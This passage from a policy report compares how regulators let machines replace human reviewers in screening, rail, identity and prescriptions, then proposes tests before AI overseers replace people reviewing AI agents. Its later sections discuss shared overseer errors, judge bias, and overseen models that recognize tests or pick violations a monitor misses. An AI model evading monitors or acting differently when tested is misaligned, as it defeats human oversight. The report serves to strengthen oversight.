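| Mammography, Sweden | Second radiologist's reading | Two radiologists | Cancers found at screening or before the next round | 105,934 women | One radiologist still reads every image | The top risk score, or no score | Swedish researchers |
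| Identity checks, US | Comparing faces and checking documents | Performance goals | Testers know which people and documents are genuine | No fixed size; 3,991 people in GSA's study | Assurance levels 1 and 2 | A match with another person's account | Independent laboratories for face software; government agencies separately |
| Identity checks, Europe | An operator's check of face and document | The provider's own targets | Testers know which attempts are fake | No fixed size | Documents with signed digital data | A printed document; in France, every approval | Providers and accredited laboratories |
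| Railway track, US | One of two weekly visual inspections | Limits on defects in the track | None for missed defects | Test programs at six railroads | One visual inspection a week remains | Too many defects per 100 miles | The railroads, with some checks by FRA |
| Prescription renewals, Utah | A doctor's approval | Agreement with doctors, with no threshold | Judgment of the company's doctors | 250 patients, then 1,000 | About 190 medicines; no new treatments | Answers outside guidelines, a conflicting dose or a request | The company; a state review has begun |

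### Patterns and exceptions

Five of the eight permissions are partial. The other three, for injectable drugs, eye screening and the lower levels of US identity proofing, allow a machine to judge every case. Among the partial permissions, AutoPap, the European identity rules and Utah's plan assign some cases to the machine and the rest to people, the mammography software replaces one of two readers, and the track equipment replaces every second inspection. The evidence a regulator needs depends on how the work is divided. If the machine handles whole cases, the regulator has to know how many of the cases it clears contain problems. If it replaces one of two readers, the regulator has to know how well the remaining reader does alone. For track, the regulator has to know how quickly a defect can become dangerous.

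Regulators have usually started with easy or low-risk cases. Utah excludes opioids, and the retinal software is not for people who already have a diagnosis. Track inspection is an exception, because the waiver matters only on the more demanding lines that need two inspections a week. The decisions also differ in who determines which cases are easy. Utah's list of medicines and the European chip rule are fixed in advance, whereas AutoPap and the mammography software rank the cases themselves. A machine that misses an abnormal slide will probably also rank it as low-risk, so its ranking gives weaker protection than a fixed list.

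Under most of these decisions, a machine may approve routine cases, such as clearing a smear or renewing a prescription, while a person handles refusals and doubtful cases. This saves the most labor because most cases are sound, but mistakes are hardest to notice in the cases the machine clears. France does the opposite with identity checks, where software may refuse an applicant but not approve one. Inspection machines also reject vials on their own, which wastes some good vials but harms no patient. NIST's rules are harder to defend because they let software reject a genuine applicant's selfie without human review.

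The studies of injectable drugs, smears and mammograms measured human reviewers' performance directly. In the other five cases, permission rests either on an assumption about how well people perform or on a fixed goal. Only the injectables rule makes the measurement routine. *Number of samples in PQ/validation of a fully automated 100% visual inspection* recommends at least ten runs of a test set made for the specific product, which avoids comparing people and machines on whole batches of, for example, 20,000 vials. ECA Academy adds that if human inspectors must meet predefined criteria, it is consistent to apply similar ones to the machine. NIST sets such criteria only for software.

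Few regulators ask whether people end up safer. The evidence on mammography comes closest to answering that question, because the MASAI trial counted the cancers that appeared after screening, though this is a less direct measure than deaths. FRA collects reports of derailments and Utah collects reports of safety incidents, but neither has set a rate at which it would withdraw permission. Accuracy is a reasonable substitute for measuring outcomes when finding a problem reliably leads to a benefit. It is a poorer substitute in breast screening because of overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

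### Equivalent level of safety in US aviation

Some sectors have a general rule for judging alternatives to what the regulations require. In US aviation, an alternative must provide an "equivalent level of safety". *Standardized Procedures for Usage of Issue Papers* (2014), a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) order, explains how the agency applies this rule to aircraft designs. The FAA can accept a design that doesn't literally comply with a standard if other features compensate. For example, if a standard prescribes the shape of a cockpit handle so that pilots can recognize it by touch, a manufacturer might propose a differently shaped handle with a distinctive texture.

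The FAA compares the design with the level of safety that the regulation was intended to provide, not with the safety of existing aircraft or how well a person would do the same job. The manufacturer must request the finding and supply all the data. Under the federal statute, as reproduced by OpenJurist, the manufacturer must also certify that other factors compensate for any standard it has not met. The local certification office makes a recommendation, which a separate directorate must approve. The FAA then publishes a memorandum that names the regulation, describes the compensating features, explains why they are enough, and records what the manufacturer must maintain for the finding to remain valid.

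The requirements are stricter for commercial space launches. *Equivalent level of safety* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020) requires the applicant to show equivalence "clearly and convincingly" and allows no substitute for several basic safety criteria.

If the aviation rule applied to railway track, FRA would have to ask what the second weekly inspection was for. Geometry equipment can compensate for lost chances to notice that the rails have moved apart, but the railroad would need something else to compensate for lost chances to notice a broken tie or a washed-out track bed. The actual waiver law is looser and lets FRA weigh all these effects together.

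The weakness of the aviation rule is that regulations rarely state the intended level of safety as a number. This is a particular problem when a regulation requires human review. A rule that requires a doctor's approval for every renewal doesn't specify how many unsuitable renewals the doctor should catch, so someone has to infer the rule's purpose before judging a substitute.

When existing standards are inadequate because a design is new or unusual, the FAA writes "special conditions" for that design, so it does not have to apply an old rule to a technology the rule's writers never considered. The agency first publishes the conditions as a proposal, and they must provide the same level of safety that the regulations were meant to provide.

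### "At least as good overall" on French railways

Under French law, a new railway, metro or tramway must have a level of risk "globally at least as good" as that of any equivalent existing system (Boucault, 2018, *Mixing Mainline and Urban Systems*). The principle is known by its French initials, GAME.

*Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), a guide from STRMTG, the agency that oversees the safety of urban transport systems, quotes the decree that applies to them. The decree covers passengers, staff and third parties, and takes account of advances in accepted practice and of operating experience. A new metro therefore can't qualify simply by matching a line built 40 years ago. The same requirement also guards against the gradual decline that can result from a chain of non-inferiority comparisons, in which each system may be slightly worse than the one before.

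"Overall" means a strength in one part of the system can make up for a weakness in another, within limits. STRMTG does not allow a higher risk of collective accidents, such as derailments and fires, in exchange for a lower risk of individual ones, such as a tram hitting a pedestrian. Suppose an existing line has an expected 0.2 deaths a year from collective accidents and 1.8 from individual ones. A new design with 0.4 and 1.2 would reduce the total from 2.0 to 1.6, but STRMTG would reject it because the collective risk doubles. FRA sets no similar limit to stop a railroad from offsetting more washouts with fewer track geometry defects.

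STRMTG also forbids counting the lives saved when people switch from cars to the new line. Roads are more dangerous than trams, so counting those lives would let designers build less safe trams. A similar rule would have excluded the best argument for the retinal software, which relied on the benefit to patients who would otherwise have had no exam. The rule makes sense if a safer tram is available at reasonable cost, but it would be harder to justify if the only alternative were no tram, or no eye exam.

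The organization proposing a system must prove that the system is safe enough. It can follow recognized standards, compare the system with an existing one, or analyze the risk of each possible accident. A comparison is acceptable only if the existing system has a good operating record, the state's inspectors accept it as a reference, and the applicant has identified every difference. For projects that need authorization, an approved independent body evaluates the proof before the state decides. STRMTG considers purely numerical proof unsuitable for a whole system because too many factors interact, but says it may be the best approach for a single function.

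On main lines, the GAME principle is now a general ban on lowering the level of safety. EPSF's *Arrêté du 9 décembre 2021* (2023), a guide from the national rail safety authority, says the government dropped the separate article on GAME because higher-ranking laws already contained the principle. France has also extended the principle to driverless road transport. If no comparable system exists, the applicant may rely on a specific safety study instead, according to STRMTG's *Principe « GAME » (Globalement Au Moins Équivalent)* (2025). Each route still needs its own analysis, because a vehicle that is safe on one road may not be safe on another.

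### The careful and competent driver in Britain

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the government to write safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The principles must also aim to make British roads safer than they would otherwise be.

The Department for Transport published draft safety principles for automated vehicles in June 2026, and the consultation closed on September 9, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), explains that the safety standard is higher than that of the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. Any data on human drivers used for comparison should therefore come from unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding drivers in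 similar places and conditions. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported the standard and 39% opposed it, some because they wanted a higher one.

The draft describes how a vehicle should behave, for example in anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather, but sets no maximum crash rate. The department argues that British trials will be too small to test a numerical target soon, and that crash statistics arrive too late to inform authorization decisions. The size of the trials is a serious difficulty, because if careful drivers had one serious crash in every 20 million miles, a company would need about 60 million miles without one to show, by the 3/n rule, that its vehicles were no worse. The paper cites research by the American company Waymo, which reported 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, but the department treats this mainly as a comparison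 with the average driver.

By testing behavior, the department assumes that vehicles that drive like careful people will crash no more often than careful people do. That is plausible, but a vehicle could pass every behavioral test and still make a rare kind of mistake that no human driver would. The planned annual reports on the vehicles' performance could reveal such mistakes, though only after authorization.

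In practice, the applicant bears the burden of proof before authorization, because the Secretary of State may authorize a vehicle only after concluding that it can drive itself safely and legally. A designated company is then responsible for ensuring that the vehicle continues to do so. The government can suspend an authorization while it investigates a suspected problem, and a single traffic offense is sufficient grounds.

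None of this applies yet, because the UK government cannot authorize any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament approve the safety principles. Its *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* gave the second half of 2027 as the target for the remaining legislation.

The second aim of the British law is to make roads safer than they would otherwise be. Self-driving cars of only average safety would achieve this if they mostly replaced bad drivers, an argument that French tram designers can't use. But the British law requires both aims to be met, so a self-driving car must still be at least as safe as a careful driver.

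### Severity of harm as an explanation

If the severity of possible harm explained the differences, regulators would demand the most evidence and keep the most human review where a mistake could do the most damage.

Within each case, regulators are generally stricter where a mistake could do more harm. FDA did not allow AutoPap to be used on high-risk slides, NIST requires a human agent at its highest assurance level, and FRA's limit for severe track defects is a twentieth of its limit for all defects. The very large mammography trial also fits this pattern, since a missed cancer can be fatal.

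The severity of the possible harm explains the differences between cases poorly. Untreated retinopathy can cause blindness, while identity fraud usually costs money, yet the FDA let software give the eye result alone and European rules still require an operator for a printed passport. A wrongly renewed blood thinner can kill, but Utah launched its renewal pilot based on a study of a different task, although doctors were to approve the first renewals. Contaminated injections can cause serious harm, yet a machine may inspect every vial after passing a test on a fairly small kit of sample vials.

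Severity might explain more if considered together with the chance to correct a mistake. A later screening may still find missed retinopathy or precancerous changes in the cervix, whereas an impostor can use a fraudulent certificate the same day. But the chance of correction doesn't explain Utah's decision either, because a blood thinner can cause a fatal bleed long before the next renewal.

### Attackers as an explanation

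The other possible explanation for the differences is that people try to defeat some checks, as impostors do with identity checks. If this were right, identity checks would have the most demanding tests and the most human review.

Only the prediction about testing is correct. Both identity regimes involve independent laboratories and repeated tests against new kinds of fakes, whereas manufacturers ran the main studies of smears and eye screening. The prediction about human review is wrong, because American and European providers face much the same attackers, but only the European rules require an operator for printed documents. A regulator can know that attackers exist without knowing whether a person would catch the attacks that software misses.

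Prescription renewals fall between the two groups. A patient could lie to obtain a drug. Excluding controlled substances removes the strongest motive to lie, though those drugs are also dangerous. Nobody is trying to hide a broken rail from the sensors, but a railroad has a reason to make its results look better, so FRA bans temporary speed limits for that purpose. The same incentive exists wherever a company tests its own product, including in medicine, so a regulator may need independent tests even when nobody is attacking the check.

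Neither explanation accounts for the different decisions on breast screening in Denmark and Britain, where the possible harm is the same and nobody is trying to deceive the software. Denmark's Capital Region removed the second reader from low-risk mammograms in 2021, while Britain is still waiting for the results of its own trial. Part of the reason may be that the Danish region was changing its own program, while the British committee advises a national service. The two may also differ in how much risk they would accept to save radiologists' time.

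## What evidence should be required before AI oversees AI in place of people

If Doctronic asked Utah to let a second AI system take over the doctors' monthly checks, the state would apparently find no published standard for that decision. Researchers have proposed tests for the related question of when a language model may replace people who label or grade text. Other requirements can be inferred from the eight earlier decisions, but no regulator has endorsed applying them to AI overseers.

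| Requirement | Earlier decision it comes from | What has to change for AI overseers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the human reviewers | Injectable drugs | Test people at their ordinary workload | Published for models that label text |
| Use cases with known answers | Injectable drugs, identity checks, mammography | Plant violations, because real ones are rare | Company practice; the use of later outcomes is inference |
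| Test enough cases | Injectable drugs, eye screening | Count distinct violations, not repeated runs | Published |
| Measure shared errors | European identity checks | Test each pair of overseer and overseen model | Published |
| Test against evasion | Identity checks | Allow for a model that notices the test | Inference |
| Retest after changes | Eye screening | Retest when either model changes | Mostly inference |
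| Limit the scope | Smears, prescription renewals | Define limits by an action's effect | Inference |
| Bring people back after poor results | Railway track | Trigger on missed violations | Inference |
| Use independent testers | Identity checks | Keep the test cases secret from both models' developers | Partly published |

### Measuring the human reviewers first

A rule that a machine must match human inspectors means little unless someone has measured how well the inspectors perform, as drug manufacturers do with the Knapp test. The same applies to people who oversee AI. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework from a research seminar, defines effective human oversight as oversight that reduces the frequency and severity of harm. By that definition, the presence of a reviewer is no evidence of effective oversight, so someone has to count what the reviewer catches.

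Test conditions matter more here than they do for vials. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, so a short test would have overstated how well they did. Utah could add fictitious requests to doctors' ordinary prescription renewal queues, such as one from a patient on a blood thinner whose record mentions a new stomach ulcer. That would show how many unsuitable renewals doctors catch on a normal day, which nobody has measured.

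### The alternative annotator test

The best-developed published procedure is the alternative annotator test. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes it for research in which a language model labels data in place of people. The test needs at least three human raters and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items that all of them have labeled. It uses the raters' collective judgment instead of an answer key.

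The researcher leaves out one rater at a time and checks, for each item, whether the model or that rater agrees better with the remaining raters. Suppose that over 100 items the two do equally well on 75, the model does better on 10 and the person does better on 15. Ties count for both, so the model scores 85% and the person 90%. The test then subtracts an allowance for the cost of human labor from the person's score. With an allowance of 20 percentage points, the model has to score significantly above 70%, and it passes (p = 0.002). With an allowance of 10 points, it fails (p = 0.16). The researcher repeats this for every rater, corrects for the number of comparisons, and accepts the model if it passes against at least half of the raters.

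On nine of the ten datasets that Calderon and colleagues tried, at least one model passed the test with at least one prompting method. But the test has several weaknesses as a standard for safety reviews.

The allowance works like a non-inferiority margin. Calderon and colleagues suggest 20 points for experts, 15 for skilled raters and 10 for crowd workers, with the highest value for experts because their time costs most. A safety regulator would probably want the smallest allowance for experts, since they usually review the decisions where a mistake does the most damage. Calderon and colleagues accept other values if the researcher can justify them, and they mention the consequences of mistakes as one reason.

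Rare problems are harder to test for. In one of the datasets, people gave the top score to 89% of the items, and Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a model giving everything the top score would pass. Similarly, an AI overseer that approved every action could pass if nearly all the actions were safe. The researchers propose weighting the items so that rare and common labels count equally. This removes the bias, but the sample still contains little information about the rare label. If one action in a sample of 100 is dangerous, their formula gives an effective sample size of about four, meaning the 100 actions provide no more information than about four equally weighted ones.

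Weak human raters also make the test easier to pass. Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report how well the raters agree with each other, but a company following the procedure could still choose careless raters.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a newer version, no longer requires the same people to label every item, so it suits workplaces where each reviewer sees different cases. The test draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's, and measures whether agreement within the panel falls. Disagreement may rise by at most 10%. If human agreement is 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, agreement in the mixed panel must stay above 0.56.

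Models passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or in 95 when each model used its best prompting method. About 100 items were often enough for the test. One dataset had a known correct answer for each image, which allowed a check of the test itself. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

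The results also support testing subgroups separately, as the draft European rules for drug manufacturing call for with types of defect. On a set of conversations that people had rated for safety, four models passed when the researchers pooled the ratings from everyone. Only one still passed when it had to match each of 13 demographic groups.

Neither test can detect errors that the model shares with the human raters, a more basic limit that Omar and colleagues state for their own test. This is acceptable when human opinion defines the right answer, as with the quality of a summary, but not when the answer is independent of opinion, as with whether a command will delete a customer's database.

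### Planted violations and later outcomes

For safety reviews, a better starting point is a variant that Calderon and colleagues describe for cases with known answers, which scores the model and each person against those answers and sets the allowance to zero. If a model scores 70 on an exam and three people score 80, 80 and 20, the model beats the human average of 60 but only one of the three people. A regulator would learn that the model beat the average only because one reviewer was very weak.

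Known answers can come from planted violations, which are unsafe actions that testers insert into a stream of ordinary ones. They serve the same purpose as the containers with particles in a Knapp kit. Anthropic's experiment used planted violations, but only one per tester, so its results can't show how the overseer compares with any individual.

The main risk is that an overseer may learn to recognize how testers made the violations, just as ECA Academy described a network learning to recognize how someone made a sample vial. A planted command might stand out because it has nothing to do with the rest of the session. Testers could reduce this risk by altering real actions as little as possible, for example by changing the folder that a command deletes, and by basing some violations on past incidents. They also need to test the overseer on sound actions, since one that blocks everything would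 catch every violation.

Later outcomes can reveal problems that nobody thought to plant as tests. The Swedish mammography trial counted cancers that appeared after a clear result, and Utah could look for hospital admissions for bleeding after an approved prescription renewal. A software company could trace each restored backup or leaked password to the approval that led to it. The method would only partly work for software, because a stolen file or a subtle flaw in a program may never be discovered, whereas a cancer eventually causes symptoms.

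Companies may want a third AI system to judge which approvals were mistakes, because people can't examine them all. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to certify that a failure rate is below a limit even when the judge makes errors. The method works, but estimating the judge's error rates considerably reduces its statistical power. Suppose one approval in 1,000 is harmful, and the judge detects 90% of harmful approvals but also wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. It will flag about 1.1% of approvals, and more than nine in ten of those flags will be wrong. Anyone who counted every flag as a harmful approval would overestimate the harm 11-fold, while a judge that flagged too little would lead them to underestimate it.

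### How many tests are enough

The same arithmetic applies to AI as to injectable drugs and retinal software. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that ruling out a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence takes 299 tests without a failure. Ruling out a 0.1% rate takes about 2,995. Seven of the eight public test suites it reviews are large enough to rule out a 1% rate, but none can rule out 0.1%, since the largest has only 2,100 prompts. If a model's true rate of harmful output were 0.1%, a suite of 313 prompts would produce no harmful output 73% of the time.

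If an AI overseer caught all 299 violations planted in a test, the test would show with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 1%. If it missed any, more planted violations would be needed to show the same thing.

| Violations missed | Tests needed to show a miss rate below 1% | Tests needed to show a miss rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | About 3,000 |
| 1 | 473 | About 4,700 |
| 2 | 628 | About 6,300 |

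The company has to set the number of tests in advance. If it can keep adding tests until the result looks good, the 95% no longer holds.

A limit on harm in actual use is much harder to prove than a limit on the miss rate. Under the 3/n rule from Eypasch and colleagues, showing that fewer than one action in a million causes harm takes about three million actions without harm. Large AI companies reach that number quickly, but someone would have to establish that all three million actions were harmless.

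The claim is easier to test in two parts. If at most one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and the overseer misses at most one dangerous action in 1,000, then at most one action in a million is dangerous and gets through. Careful people could support the first part by examining about 3,000 randomly chosen actions and finding none dangerous. The second part needs about 3,000 planted violations with no miss. This replaces three million checks with 6,000, but it assumes that the planted violations are as hard to catch as real ones and that the agents don't become more dangerous after the test. Confidence in the combined claim is only about 90%, because either part could be wrong.

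The tests also have to be different from each other. Running 30 violations ten times each gives 300 results but tests only 30 violations, for the same reason that a small Knapp kit gives little evidence about defects it doesn't contain. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) points out that rare software failures can be concentrated in particular kinds of input, which makes them hard to find by random sampling. To show a miss rate below 1% for each of ten types of violation, such as deleting data or revealing passwords, a regulator would need 2,990 tests instead of 299.

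### Errors that two models share

Suppose an AI overseer and a second check each miss 10% of violations. If their errors are independent, both will miss the same violation only 1% of the time. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. With miss rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation ρ between the errors, the joint miss rate is

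p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two checks each miss 10% of problems and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both will miss the same problem 5.5% of the time (1% plus 0.5 × 9%). The second check then catches less than half of the problems the first one misses, instead of the nine-tenths it would catch if their misses were independent. French and German agencies raised the same concern about people and software that examine the same poor video. The concern is more serious for AI because companies train many models on similar data with similar methods.

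Research since 2025 has found that language models' errors are strongly correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Errors were more correlated between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies. One model from Google and one from Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. A regulator therefore can't assume that two models err independently because they come from different companies.

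*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) found a similar pattern across 130 models, whose mistakes became more alike as they became more capable. These models are now old and the tests were multiple-choice, so the exact figures may not apply to current systems that approve actions. But the trend gives no reason to expect that improving the models will be enough to solve the problem.

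Adding more AI overseers helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how one sentence relates to another, with the majority view of 100 people as the reference standard. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula, the nine models were therefore equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39)), and no number of equally correlated models could provide more than about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Human raters also share errors, but less so, with comparable figures of 4.0 to 5.8 votes on three datasets.

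Other tasks show the same thing. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

Choosing an overseer from a different company than the overseen model may only slightly reduce the errors they share. Gorbett and colleagues tested how well 15 models judged whether statements were true, reading the judgments from signals inside the models instead of their written answers. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the signals, that share rose slightly. Each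 model's own error rate mattered as much as the correlation.

In Anthropic's experiment, an extreme example, the formula gives a correlation of only about 0.09 between the testers' errors and the AI overseer's. The testers still added almost nothing, because they missed 86% of the dangerous commands. A regulator should therefore look at the joint miss rate and not accept a low correlation or a different supplier as enough evidence. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that correlations between pairs cannot show how often three or more checks all fail together, so a regulator would have to measure that too.

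The most relevant cases for testing an AI overseer are the mistakes of the model it oversees. An overseer might miss 5% of violations that people wrote but 20% of those that the overseen model committed by mistake, because both models misread the user's instruction in the same way. Kim and colleagues similarly advise calibrating each pair of models against known answers.

Some errors that two models share can be found without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues give two models a statement and its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If both models accept both statements, they share an error, because one of the statements must be false. A company could likewise ask two overseers, in separate sessions, whether the user had authorized an action and whether the action went beyond what the user had authorized. The number of times both overseers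 answered yes to both questions would be a minimum for their shared errors. The true number could be far higher, because overseers that are consistently wrong don't contradict themselves.

### Judges that favor models like themselves

An overseer may also be lenient toward a model that resembles it. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others, and the judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was ten percentage points more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions. This correlation doesn't prove that similarity causes the leniency.

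Hiding the author's name may not do much to reduce an AI judge's bias toward its own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges ranked them, and concealing who had written the answers removed only about 8% of the bias. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), however, ten models judged selections from a shared list, which carry no writing style. The models' preference for their own selections disappeared in blind tests, but labeling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, whoever had made it.

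The two results are compatible if much of the bias comes from the style of the text and some from knowing the author. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) also warns that genuine differences in quality can look like favoritism in simple comparisons. A reasonable test would present the same planted violation in the overseen model's style and in another model's, with and without a label naming the author, and compare the miss rates. Auto mode already removes the agent's explanations before the overseer judges a command, which probably removes some of these cues.

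### An overseen model that recognizes the test

Identity checks are the closest precedent for AI overseeing AI, because impostors also adapt to the check. A regulator could follow their example by requiring separate limits for each type of attack, new attacks in every round of testing, and testers who are paid to get past the overseer.

The comparison is limited because an overseen model, unlike a fake face in a laboratory, might recognize a test and behave well until it is over. It could therefore commit far fewer violations during testing than in use. FRA could forbid railroads from using a method that made their results look better during a measurement, but a rule against behaving differently in tests doesn't bind a model.

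A regulator shouldn't accept a low rate of violations in a test as evidence that the overseen model is safe or that a weak overseer is good enough, because the overseen model may behave better when it suspects a test. Planted violations avoid part of this problem because testers write them and don't need the overseen model to misbehave. But the overseer is also a model and might be more careful when it suspects a test. Testers could plant violations in live work, with a safeguard that stops any planted command from running, and give the overseer no sign of which actions are theirs. If the overseer catches 99% of planted violations but only half of the real ones that people later discover, the planted ones are too easy or too recognizable.

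These are inferences, and the figure of 299 tests assumes that real violations resemble the planted ones. A capable model looking for the overseer's weaknesses would choose the violations the overseer is most likely to miss, and no sample size can rule that out.

### Updates, limits and reversion

The FDA lets makers of medical software agree in advance on future changes and tests. The same approach could work for AI overseers, but the plan would have to cover both the overseer and the model it oversees, because an update to the overseen model can create errors that are new to the overseer. If each model changed once a month and every change required 299 new violations, testers would have to write about 7,200 a year. They could write fewer by keeping part of the set secret and reusing it, so that old and new versions are tested on the same cases, and replacing the rest each time. As with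 IDx-DR's stored images, however, a developer can gradually tune a product to a test that is reused.

Limits on scope carry over well, especially fixed lists such as Utah's list of medicines. An equivalent list for coding agents would name effects that always need human review, such as deleting backups, making payments above a set amount or changing the overseer. A list of commands would be weaker, because agents can sometimes get the same effect by editing a file.

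A reversion rule also makes sense, but it needs a different trigger from the rules for track and for auto mode, which would not take effect if the machine began to miss more problems. Planted violations measure misses directly. Suppose a company plants 300 a month, and people take over again if the overseer misses eight or more. An overseer with a true miss rate of 1% would trigger the rule by chance in about one month in 100. If its miss rate rose to 5%, it would trigger the rule in about 98 months in 100.

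Whoever writes the planted violations should not work for a company that makes either model. Identity checks already rely on accredited laboratories, and Apollo Research has proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies. If an outside tester uses AI to write the violations or grade the results, the independence requirement should cover that AI too, because a model that shares the overseer's blind spots may never generate the violations that the overseer would miss.

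### Objections to these requirements

**Matching ordinary reviewers is too low a standard.** A reviewer who catches one dangerous command in seven offers little protection, and *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that a person who rubber-stamps a machine's output provides no meaningful oversight. An AI overseer could be better than such a reviewer and still be unsafe. As the British rule for self-driving cars suggests, regulators should compare the AI with a careful and competent reviewer who has enough time. Where a single mistake could be catastrophic, they should also set a fixed upper limit on the miss rate. The measured performance of ordinary reviewers is still useful, because it shows whether people would be safer or less safe than they are today.

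These requirements call for people to take part in a test and check samples. That is far less work than reviewing every action, which no company could have people do when there are millions. If three reviewers each judged 299 planted violations mixed with 2,691 sound actions, at ten seconds per action, the human baseline would take about 25 hours in total. At three minutes per action, which might be realistic for prescriptions, it would take about 450. Violations would be much more common in this test than in ordinary work, so the reviewers would probably be more alert than usual, which would make the comparison somewhat harder for the AI overseer.

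The objection is stronger against returning to human review. A company that has replaced the people who reviewed millions of actions can't rehire them in a week. Its realistic fallback is to stop the agents or limit them to few enough actions for people to review.

**A human fallback works only if reviewers keep their skills.** Reviewers who rarely decide anything may be unable to take over. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a randomized study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans, and 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance came from relying on it too much. This shows overreliance while the AI is present rather than a lasting loss of skill, but both would weaken the fallback. An amending regulation in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the EU AI Act's duties for the listed high-risk uses, including human oversight, to December 2, 2027. Until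 then, according to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, only contracts can settle whether the human fallback is real.

A company could keep human reviewers in practice by having them judge a random sample of actions, including planted violations, every month before they see the overseer's verdict. This would also test whether they still have the skill. If their results fell below the original baseline, the regulator would know that human review no longer worked as a fallback and could require a shutdown plan instead.

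**Requiring strict proof delays a safer check.** Suppose agents take a million actions a month, of which 1,000 are dangerous. At the rates in Anthropic's experiment, users would let through about 864 of these and the AI overseer about 110, so each month of delay would allow about 750 more dangerous actions. That is a serious drawback, and a regulator that ignored it could do more harm than good.

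Fifty planted violations would be enough to show that an overseer catching 89% is better than users catching 14%, because the difference is so large. Large samples are needed only to show very low miss rates, which matter most for actions that can't be undone. A regulator could therefore accept a small study for low-risk actions and require a large one before people stop reviewing the rest.

The regulator could also allow the AI overseer to start at once alongside the human reviewers, as FDA first did with AutoPap. This would provide most of the safety benefit immediately, and waiting to replace the reviewers would mainly take up more of their time. People may pay less attention once they know that a machine is also checking, so the company would have to keep measuring the reviewers' performance in the meantime.
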